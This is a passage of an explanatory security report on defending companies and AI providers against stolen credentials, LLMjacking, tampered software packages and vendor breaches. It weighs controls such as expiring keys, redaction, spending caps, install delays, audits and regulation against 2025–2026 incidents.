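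A program does not need a stored key if it receives a short-lived credential each time it starts, as TanStack's release jobs did. If LiteLLM had done this, the tampered scanner would have found no permanent publishing key to steal, and the attack would have stopped there.

Google Cloud reports that in late 2025 an intruder entered a company using Amazon cloud keys that had probably leaked in 2022, during a security incident at a password-management provider. If the keys had expired after an hour, the intruder could not have used them.

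There appears to be no equivalent of Microsoft's study for short-lived credentials, so the evidence comes from individual cases and tests with planted keys. In Entro's test, someone tried a leaked key after 17 minutes on average. At that speed, a thief would have 43 minutes to use a one-hour credential that leaked as soon as the program received it. Expiry helps most with credentials that sit in logs, backups and datasets until somebody finds them. It helps much less against malware already on the machine, as at TanStack.

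Thieves can also steal the ability to request new credentials. Google Cloud describes an intrusion that began in August 2025, when a tampered version of Nx's software stole a GitHub token from a developer at an unnamed company. Two days later, a group used the token to explore the company's GitHub account, where it obtained a service account's credentials with a tool that extracts secrets from build systems. The company had set up its Amazon cloud account to trust its GitHub build jobs, so the jobs could request temporary credentials instead of using a permanent key. The group used the service account to request temporary credentials too. These allowed it to create new roles, and it created one with full administrator rights less than 72 hours after the token was stolen. It copied files from the company's storage buckets, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's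 private code public.

Even after replacing a stored key with temporary credentials, the company lost control of its cloud account, mainly because a job that installs software had permission to create administrators. Google Cloud recommends letting such a job update existing systems but not create roles, and requiring a second person to approve the riskiest changes.

Companies often use expiring and permanent credentials side by side, and an intruder can pick the weaker one. The North Korean group held a token that expired, so it installed a backdoor to keep its access. It then found a permanent database login in a program's environment variables.

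### Limits on what a key can do and where it works

A key's owner can limit what the key permits and which network addresses it works from. Limiting permissions reduces the damage from a stolen key, but it can't protect data that the key's rightful user needs. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that, according to Uber, the credentials stolen from its provider did not open any other Uber systems. The thief was confined to one storage environment, but that environment held everything the provider was supposed to read.

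A network limit might have stopped the attack on Cursor at the first step. If the key issued to Fireworks had worked only from Fireworks' own addresses, an intruder elsewhere could not have used it to copy the traces. Cursor has not said where the intruder connected from. Afterwards, Cursor expanded network restrictions across its service providers "where possible." Restrictions may be impractical for a vendor that runs on rented servers, because its addresses may change often or be shared with others, and some services don't offer them. The limit also fails if the intruder works from inside the vendor's network, as happened when an intruder ran programs on Fireworks' development machines.

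To stop thieves from copying data out, a company has to limit where its databases can send files, as well as where requests can come from. Google Cloud describes thieves who copied data from Snowflake databases straight into their own Amazon storage buckets. It also says a perimeter around the victim's important systems in the Nx case would have prevented the theft and destruction, even though the intruders had administrator credentials. That is plausible but untested, and Google sells such perimeters. The protection would also depend on whether those credentials let the intruders turn the perimeter off.

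Companies can also restrict keys to AI services by model and by usage, and Sugue lists both restrictions among Google's recommendations. A key that can only run one small model is worth little to a reseller, because buyers want the most capable models.

### Removing secrets before storage

Redaction software searches text for credentials and replaces them with a placeholder. If Cursor's software had caught every credential before the company stored the traces, the intruder would still have had the coding sessions but could not have used them to get into Cursor's internal tools.

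Cursor says a small number of traces contained credentials that "had not been redacted," which suggests it was already redacting others. Even a filter that misses very little may therefore not be good enough. Notion had a similar problem. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) says the company later reported that the exposed data included API keys for other companies' services.

Software can easily recognise a key with a fixed format, such as Amazon's, but a password typed in the middle of a sentence can look like any other word. A stricter filter will catch more such passwords but also delete harmless strings that developers need, such as file fingerprints and error codes.

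The filter should run before storage, because a later clean-up leaves a period when the secret is readable and may miss copies in backups. The Hacker News reports that LLMjacking groups searched access logs for credentials to the victims' other cloud accounts. The North Korean group changed its victim's build system to print service-account tokens in the logs. Redaction might have removed those tokens, although someone who controls what a system prints could probably disguise them.

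For data a company has already stored, the alternative is secret scanning, which runs the same kind of search over old files. Cursor added it to all its code repositories after the breach and extended it to other internal data. The owner also has to cancel any secret a scan finds.

### Rotation after a breach

To rotate a credential, a company issues a new one, gives it to every program that used the old one, and cancels the old one. If it cancels the old one too early, any program still using it stops working. Cursor began with the credentials that posed the highest risk. It also emailed customers' administrators a list of the keys to replace. It asked the services that had issued those keys to cancel them, which could protect customers who never read the email.

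As Grafana Labs found, missing one credential can undo the work of rotating the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 300 credentials and its staff have a 1% chance of overlooking each one. On average they will miss three, and the chance that they miss none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Even careful staff should therefore expect gaps. The company can reduce the danger by watching for any use of an old credential after the rotation.

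An intruder may also have made new credentials that aren't on the list. Sugue describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted service accounts while watching the victim's billing page to track the cost of the theft. Cancelling the key that first let the attacker in would not have removed those accounts. According to 杨, Fireworks replaced the affected keys and also removed excess privileges and blocked the creation of unauthorised credentials.

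By default, Google automatically disables a service-account key for its cloud if it detects that the key is public. Yet Truffle Security found thousands of these keys in public datasets on Hugging Face, and they still worked. Google may not have searched those files, or the owners may have changed the default. A company therefore can't assume that a provider will find and disable its leaked keys.

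### Detecting a thief with a valid credential

A thief with a valid credential can look like an ordinary user, as happened at Uber. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* reports that Uber's own cloud security team managed the storage environment and followed its usual processes, but no alert went off. In another case in Google Cloud's report, a group linked to Iran used stolen credentials for remote access, stayed in a network for more than two years, and took almost a terabyte of data.

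A useful alert on storage reads would compare each credential's activity with its past activity. Suppose a bucket holds 150,000 files, and a vendor reads the 2,000 newest ones each night from two network addresses. The company could set alerts for a read from a third address, a read of an old file, or more than 4,000 reads in a day. Someone who tried to copy the whole bucket at once would trigger at least two of these alerts. If the company used only the daily limit, an intruder who knew it could copy 2,000 extra files a day without triggering an alert, but copying the whole bucket would take 75 days.

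This works for a vendor whose access follows a regular pattern. A training job may read an entire dataset many times in a week and then nothing for a month, so a limit on volume would either raise constant false alarms or be too high to help. For training data, the network address and the identity of the program are probably better signals. The company also needs a record of individual reads, which many storage services don't keep unless the customer turns it on and pays for it. Google Cloud reports that spies and ransomware gangs have been destroying logs, so the company should keep a copy of the record that its ordinary administrators can't change.

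Rare actions are easier to monitor than reads. In the Nx case, an alert for a build account creating an administrator could have caught the intruders as they gained full control. The company noticed the activity three days after the first theft. Sugue reports that Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of a language-model service as a critical incident. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never used such a service, so an alert on activation would have produced almost no false alarms.

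Canary tokens have the same advantage, because no employee or program has a reason to use one. If Cursor had put a few fake keys in its trace bucket, the intruder would probably have tried them along with the real ones. A fake key among LiteLLM's environment variables might also have revealed the tampered scanner. A company that puts a different fake key in each location can also see which location leaked.

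Dragos's experiment showed that thieves take this bait, but the alarm sounds only when they try a fake key, after they have copied everything. If a bucket contains as many fake keys as real ones, a thief who tries them in random order has an even chance of setting off the alarm on the first attempt.

### Spending limits

A spending limit caps the cost of LLMjacking, although it doesn't keep thieves out. Sugue reports that thieves left one victim with almost $1 million in charges and, separately, that thieves in one case made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. If a single theft reached $1 million in eight hours, the charges would average $125,000 an hour. At that rate, a victim that took four hours to notice and cancel the key would lose $500,000. A hard cap of $10,000 would stop the charges after about five minutes.

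That rate is hypothetical, but Google and Mandiant did see charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The trade site MSSP Alert gives two figures from 2024. One is an estimate that thieves could spend $46,000 a day, and the other is the $30,000 that one victim owed after three hours.

| Rate of theft | Charges per hour | Cost of a four-hour delay | Time to reach a $10,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
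| $46,000 a day | about $1,900 | about $7,700 | about 5 hours |
| $100,000 a day | about $4,200 | about $17,000 | about 2.4 hours |
| $30,000 in three hours | $10,000 | $40,000 | 1 hour |
| $1 million in eight hours (hypothetical) | $125,000 | $500,000 | about 5 minutes |

At the lowest rate, a company that responds in four hours doesn't need the cap. At the highest rate, an emailed warning helps little, because no one is likely to read it and act within five minutes.

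When a thief reaches a hard cap, the company's own users also lose the service until someone replaces the key and raises the limit. Whatever its size, the cap is worth having if an hour of this outage would cost the company less than an hour of theft. At the highest rate in the table, the company would be better off without a cap only if the outage cost more than $125,000 an hour, which is possible for a large product. A sudden rise in genuine demand could also trigger the cap. A separate cap for each key would limit the outage to one application.

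A company that doesn't use language models should set its cap to zero, since it loses nothing by doing so. A zero cap would have prevented the charges for those of Google's victims that had never switched the service on, unless the intruder could raise it. The cap should therefore be kept in an account that production credentials can't change.

A cap also depends on how quickly the provider adds up the charges. If the total is an hour out of date, a thief at the highest rate can spend another $125,000 before the cap takes effect. A limit on requests per minute acts sooner. The thieves who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours averaged over 1,000 a minute. With a limit of 60 a minute, they could have made at most 28,800 calls in that time, less than 6% as many. The company would have to set the limit above its own busiest minute, so this kind of limit works best for applications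 with few users.

These limits may soon matter to more companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

### Why well-known controls leave gaps

None of these controls is new, and most of the companies in these cases employed people who knew them well. Readers may fairly ask why these companies still lost data and whether repeating the advice will help.

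Several victims had the right control but left an exception. Nx required a second person's approval for releases of its main products but overlooked its editor extension. Cursor apparently redacted most credentials, and Grafana Labs replaced nearly all of its own. Applying a control everywhere is much harder than knowing which control to use, because a large company has thousands of places where an exception could occur and an intruder needs only one.

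Breach reports also exaggerate how often the controls fail. A company whose network restriction blocked a thief has no breach to disclose and may not know about the attempt. Meyer and colleagues' study is more informative about the failure rate than any of the case reports, because it includes the accounts that stayed safe.

Adoption of multi-factor login is growing but uneven. Meyer and colleagues say that its use rose by more than 400% between 2019 and 2022, and their estimates imply that about half of the business accounts they studied had it by 2022. However, most of the suppliers that Verizon examined still had gaps. The growth also did little to protect the keys that programs use, which have no second factor.

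Stricter defaults may do more than advice. Weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1% of break-ins on Google's cloud in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second, and Google thinks its safer default settings may be part of the reason for the drop. But the share that began with software flaws rose sharply over the same period, and Google doesn't publish totals, so the number of break-ins involving weak or missing credentials may not have fallen. If total break-ins grew by 73%, that number stayed the same.

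There is much less evidence on the cost and inconvenience of these controls. Meyer and colleagues note that registering a second device and entering codes can put people off or lock them out of their accounts. Cursor and Fireworks both switched off services after their breaches, but neither has said what this cost. Most of the expense is probably staff time and interrupted service. A company bears that expense every time it tightens a control, but it may never suffer a breach, and much of the loss from a breach can fall on others, such as the drivers whose licences Uber had shared with Fireworks.

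## Defences for suppliers, software and shared data

Uber, Notion and the companies that installed the tampered LiteLLM packages all suffered from break-ins that began at another company. A customer can't fix a supplier's systems, but it can choose which software to install and when, decide what data to share, and prepare to stop using a vendor quickly.

### Fixed versions and component lists

Pinning keeps a tampered new release out until someone at the company decides to update. It has to cover build tools and indirect dependencies as well as the packages a developer chose. The attack on LiteLLM came through an unpinned scanner.

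Requiring a specific version of a package can be weak protection, because someone with a publishing key may be able to change that version's files. Many installers therefore keep a lockfile, which records each package's exact version and a hash computed from its contents. If anyone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches. According to *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026), pnpm, a popular installer for JavaScript packages, now stops when a hash doesn't match and rejects lockfile entries that have no hash. PyPI no longer accepts new files for a release more than 14 days old, so someone with a stolen key can't add a tampered file to a version that people have trusted for years.

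Nesbitt also reports that version 12 of npm's own installer blocks packages from running scripts during installation unless the developer allows it. Malicious packages often use these scripts to steal keys. An attacker can still put key-stealing code in the package itself, where it runs when the developer starts the program.

A component list, also called a software bill of materials, records every package and version in a product. It helps a company find out after an attack whether it installed a bad version, but it doesn't prevent the attack. Software usually checks the list against public advisories, so it misses malicious packages that have no advisory. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious packages that were downloaded more than 40,000 times while advisories did not cover all such threats. The list should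 also include what developers install on their own machines. Nx missed the malicious TanStack package because it checked only its own repositories.

### Waiting before installing a release

A company can also set its installers to ignore any release less than, say, seven days old, which gives the registry time to remove a malicious one.

In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, including the one on LiteLLM. In each, someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day before installing a new release would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

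In a smaller, less favourable count, the engineer William Woodruff found that eight of ten supply-chain attacks lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Ten cases are too few to show whether the true share is closer to 80% or 98%.

Both counts leave out attacks that nobody has discovered, and some attacks last much longer. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, or about 28 a day. Far more people install a package like LiteLLM and might notice something wrong, so waiting a week probably protects users of popular packages much better than users of obscure ones.

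The wait also helps only if the registry removes the malicious versions people find. For the Go programming language, a central service keeps copies of packages so that developers can always get the same version again. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that this service can keep supplying a malicious version after the original repository is gone.

If everyone waited to install new releases, there might be no early users to notice an attack. Registries and security companies can examine a release without using it in a product, and npm now scans new packages, but early users still discover some attacks. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes an attack on the AI package Ultralytics that developers reported after finding hidden cryptocurrency miners in their own applications. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* warns that attackers may also write malware that stays inactive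 until the usual waiting period has passed.

Delaying ordinary updates seems to cause modest inconvenience. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, reports that a seven-day waiting rule blocked 71 downloads at one company in twelve days, about six a day. All the blocked downloads he checked were normal releases.

Few projects had adopted a waiting period for updates by spring 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, and found that 135 had tried its waiting period. Seven days was the most common choice. Another project had mistyped the setting, so its updates were not delayed. An old installer had ignored a similar setting before the Nx breach. The latest versions of npm and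 pnpm stop with an error when they don't recognise a setting. Dependabot has waited three days by default since August 2026.

By default, recent versions of pnpm wait until a release is a day old before installing it, but they will install a newer release if they find no older one that fits. The wait becomes strict only when the developer sets it explicitly.

### When the update is an urgent fix

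The tampered LiteLLM packages harmed people who updated immediately, but waiting to update can also be risky. In April 2026, a month after that attack, LiteLLM's developers fixed a flaw that let a stranger read a gateway's database without logging in. People who delayed installing the fix remained exposed. SC Media's *litellm exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via sql injection bug* notes that the exploitation of this flaw was the second attack in five weeks.

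*CVE-2026-42208* (Paganini, 2026) dates the fix to 19 April. GitHub's global advisory database, which tools such as Dependabot check for known flaws, listed the flaw on 24 April. Sysdig's report, *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), recorded the first attack early on 26 April. The attacker directly targeted the tables that hold model providers' keys and the gateway's environment variables, but Clark saw no sign that anyone then used a stolen key.

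| Rule for updates | Earliest installation of the fix | Time left before the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 19 April | 6 to 7 days |
| Three-day wait | 22 April | 3 to 4 days |
| Seven-day wait, lifted when the database lists the flaw | 24 April | 36 hours |
| Seven-day wait without exceptions | 26 April | At most about 4 hours |

Several tools, including Dependabot, now offer the exception in the third row. It would have left companies 36 hours to install the update, but from Friday afternoon to early Sunday morning, when many have nobody at work to do it. The exception should depend on an independent advisory, because someone who stole a publishing key could describe a tampered release as an urgent fix.

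*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) argues against waiting, because companies often can't safely delay security patches. Delay matters less for most flaws, though. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) found that the number of flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 was only 1.4% of the number published. Among the exploited flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days. But attackers had already used 23% of them by the day of publication, so any delay in patching those flaws leaves companies exposed.

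Garrity also cites a directive from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that calls for fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Such directives bind federal civilian agencies, so an agency that always waits seven days before installing new releases could miss the deadline. Companies can set their own policy, and the best one is probably to wait a week for ordinary releases but make an exception for security fixes. Someone also has to be available to approve those fixes at weekends.

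### What provenance checks add

A company that refused every package without a provenance attestation would block a lot of legitimate software. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, only about half of popular npm packages and a quarter of randomly chosen ones had signed provenance.

A less drastic, optional setting in pnpm refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. It is meant to catch releases uploaded with a stolen key, which lack the usual attestation. Santos-Grueiro applied this rule to the same 41 malicious releases.

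| Defence | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 |
|---|---|
| Provenance comparison alone | 17 |
| One-day wait alone | 36 |
| Seven-day wait alone | 40 |
| One-day wait and provenance comparison | 41 |

The perfect score in the last row is fragile. The comparison catches five releases that the one-day wait misses, but the registry no longer holds those five, so Santos-Grueiro had to infer that they lacked attestations. The attackers could also have evaded the rule for 15 of the 17 releases by adding evidence themselves.

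LiteLLM had published no attestations before the attack, so the comparison would have missed its malicious versions. Santos-Grueiro also counted 119 malicious versions that attackers published through projects' own trusted systems, as they did at TanStack, and the rule would have accepted all of them.

The setting can also block security fixes. It stopped the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and one old release of the semver package caused 14 of those failures. That release fixed a security flaw, but a maintainer had published it by hand without an attestation. A company can exempt that exact version, but exempting the whole package would also let in any later tampered version.

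A waiting period therefore seems the better first step, with provenance checks as a supplement. Attestations may become more useful as more projects adopt them, because the rule works only when there is an earlier attestation to compare with.

### Sending vendors less data and keeping it for less time

A company can limit what a vendor's breach exposes by removing the fields the job doesn't need before sending a record, or by replacing them with invented ones. Notion's loss of synthetic test data through Fireworks, for example, harmed no customers. A company testing software that reads driver's licences could similarly begin with invented licences. The final test may still need real ones, since invented images rarely include every kind of glare, damage and bad photography, but a small sample might be enough.

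Deleting data on a schedule limits how much an attacker can steal. If a company sends a vendor 10,000 transcripts a day and keeps them for a year, the vendor's storage holds 3.65 million at any time. With a 30-day limit it holds 300,000, or 92% fewer. Cursor's exposed traces were mostly from 2025, so a six-month limit would have removed most of them before October 2026, along with any credentials in them. Cursor would have had less data for training, though it could have kept a cleaned copy that no vendor could access.

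Automatic deletion has to include backups and copies made for experiments. It also has to happen before a break-in, whereas Notion's deletion at Fireworks came afterwards.

### Opening datasets in isolation

Data coming into a company needs a different precaution, because opening a file can run a stranger's code, as happened at Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 753 posts by developers of AI projects and found that one of the most frequent security problems was unsafe deserialization, which means loading a saved file in a format that can contain instructions as well as data. They also found that developers had few solutions for security problems in models and data, and that many of these solutions were indirect.

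A company can reduce the danger by splitting the work between two machines. One job downloads the dataset without opening it and passes the files to a disposable machine with no credentials or network connection. That machine opens the files and converts them to a format that cannot contain code. Another job then checks the result and copies it into the company's storage.

Cloud machines can often request credentials from a service inside the cloud, so the company must also block access to that service. Malicious code that takes over the disposable machine then has no data worth stealing, cannot send anything out, and would need a second flaw to escape. The conversion does not prevent data poisoning, since poisoned text is still valid text in the new format.

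### What zero data retention covers

If a provider keeps its promise of zero data retention, an intruder who arrives next month can't read this month's prompts and outputs.

A zero-retention promise doesn't cover data that customers ask a provider to keep. To run the service, the provider has to store training datasets, trained models, uploaded files and the secrets for evaluation jobs. Providers also keep billing records. The losses at Fireworks were mostly in these categories, so zero retention may have worked there for the data it covered.

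The retention promise also can't protect data that stays in the customer's own storage. Fireworks read Uber's licence images and Cursor's traces from storage that those companies had set up, so its retention policy didn't affect how long the files existed. The promise doesn't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive, and OpenRouter's removals suggest that some providers may not honour it.

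David suggests asking any AI vendor what data it holds and what else it can reach. Customers should ask this about each feature separately, because one of a vendor's products may store nothing while another stores everything.

### What a SOC 2 audit tests

Many vendors answer security questions with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report is more useful because the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

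The auditor normally tests a sample. Suppose 400 people left a vendor during the year and four of them kept their accounts by mistake. An intruder needs only one of those accounts, but an auditor who checks 25 of the 400 leavers has a 77% chance of missing all four.

The vendor also helps decide which systems the audit covers. The audit may include the main product but leave out research machines like those in the second Fireworks break-in, and the report can exclude the controls of the vendor's own suppliers. SOC 2 auditors don't try to break in, and their report can't show what happened after the audit period ended. The report is still worth requesting because it gives some evidence that a vendor removes old accounts and reviews access. Customers should read the system description and the list of failed tests, not just check that a report exists.

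### Contracts and practice in cutting a vendor off

Contracts often require a vendor to report a breach within a fixed time. The event that starts the deadline matters at least as much as its length. After discovering the misuse of its credentials, Fireworks took three days to tell Uber and almost four weeks to tell Notion. If the deadline starts only when a vendor confirms that an intruder read a particular customer's data, the contract might allow most of that delay. A better clause would require notice as soon as the vendor suspects misuse of any credential that gives access to the customer's data. Customers would receive more false alarms, but they could replace keys while the investigation continued.

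A contract can also require the vendor to name its own suppliers, keep access logs, hand over a copy of any exposed data and delete the rest on request. These terms do not prevent theft. A small customer may not be able to negotiate them, so it has more reason to limit what it sends.

A company can cut off a vendor without negotiating, but doing so can break its own products. Notion disabled its Insights feature during the investigation and stopped running open-weight models through Fireworks. A company that has practised this knows in advance which features will fail and whether another provider can take over.

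In a useful drill, staff list every credential a vendor holds and every secret the company stores with that vendor. They then cancel the vendor's access at a quiet time and check that the old credentials no longer work. The aim is to shorten the time between the decision to cancel access and the last successful request. If this takes two days because nobody knows who owns a key, the company can discover the problem before a real attack.

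### Running models in-house

A company can avoid inference providers by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. This works best for a company with sensitive data, a steady workload and staff who can maintain the servers. No outside company then stores its prompts or fine-tuning data, and the company isn't exposed when thieves attack a provider to reach thousands of customers. Dragos found thefts at three providers that hadn't noticed them, so a specialist's monitoring is not necessarily better than the company's own. A company that runs a model itself can also use it to investigate a break-in, as Hugging Face did.

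A specialist provider makes more sense for a company that has no security team or needs a model whose maker doesn't release the weights. Running a model in-house means running inference servers and often a gateway, each with its own flaws and dependencies. Garrity counted 28 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited in AI products, many of them in free software that companies install themselves. In attacks on one such product, LangFlow, intruders collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. The tampered LiteLLM packages in March did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service.

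No study appears to compare how often breaches result from running a model in-house and from using a provider. The deciding factor is probably whether the company can install an urgent fix within a day or two. If it can't, moving a model in-house may replace the provider's well-defended system with a neglected one. A company can also keep identity documents and source code on its own machines and send less sensitive requests to a provider.

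### Binding rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding security duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These makers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

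These duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026.

The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 is more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including outside criminals and insiders. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of it.

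Most of the losses in 2026 would fall outside the Act's security duties, which cover the model, not the customer's data. Fireworks mostly ran models that other companies had made. If the stolen data is personal and European law applies, the General Data Protection Regulation is more relevant. It requires a vendor to tell its customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer then usually has 72 hours to tell the regulator. The theft of an API key that gives no access to personal data may trigger neither law.

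### Official advice

*AI Data Security* (2025) is non-binding guidance from CISA, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends getting data from reliable sources and recording where it came from. It also recommends encrypting data, restricting access according to its sensitivity, deleting it securely and reassessing the risks regularly.

Their most useful advice against poisoning is to check data with hashes and sign every authorised revision. If an intruder added 250 documents to a signed dataset, the signature would no longer match. This protection would fail if the intruder could also use the signing key, so the key should not be on the machine that stores the data.

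NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned guides, called overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project's title included "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order on terminology.

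The overlays add little for now. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, an outline for predictive models, in January 2026. It had hoped to issue the first full public draft in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but its project page listed none as of October 2026. NIST says organisations will be free to adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. The guide for AI developers could eventually be the most relevant to training pipelines, since the project covers training data and model weights.

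### RAND's security levels

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues), which proposed five levels of protection against model theft. Each level describes the attackers that a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
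| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND concluded that stopping the most capable attackers would require much more investment over several years. Its security levels are not a legal standard. They concern model weights, so a laboratory could protect its weights well and still lose customers' prompts through a vendor.

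Leading laboratories have used similar scales to set targets. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model for the first time. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. It is close to RAND's level 3, though not an exact match because it does not cover sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, refers to RAND directly and recommends protection from level 2 to level 4, depending on what a model can do.

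These are the laboratories' own targets, not results from outside testing, and they predate the break-ins of 2026. Customers therefore can't use them to judge how well a laboratory protects its weights today, let alone how well it protects customer data.
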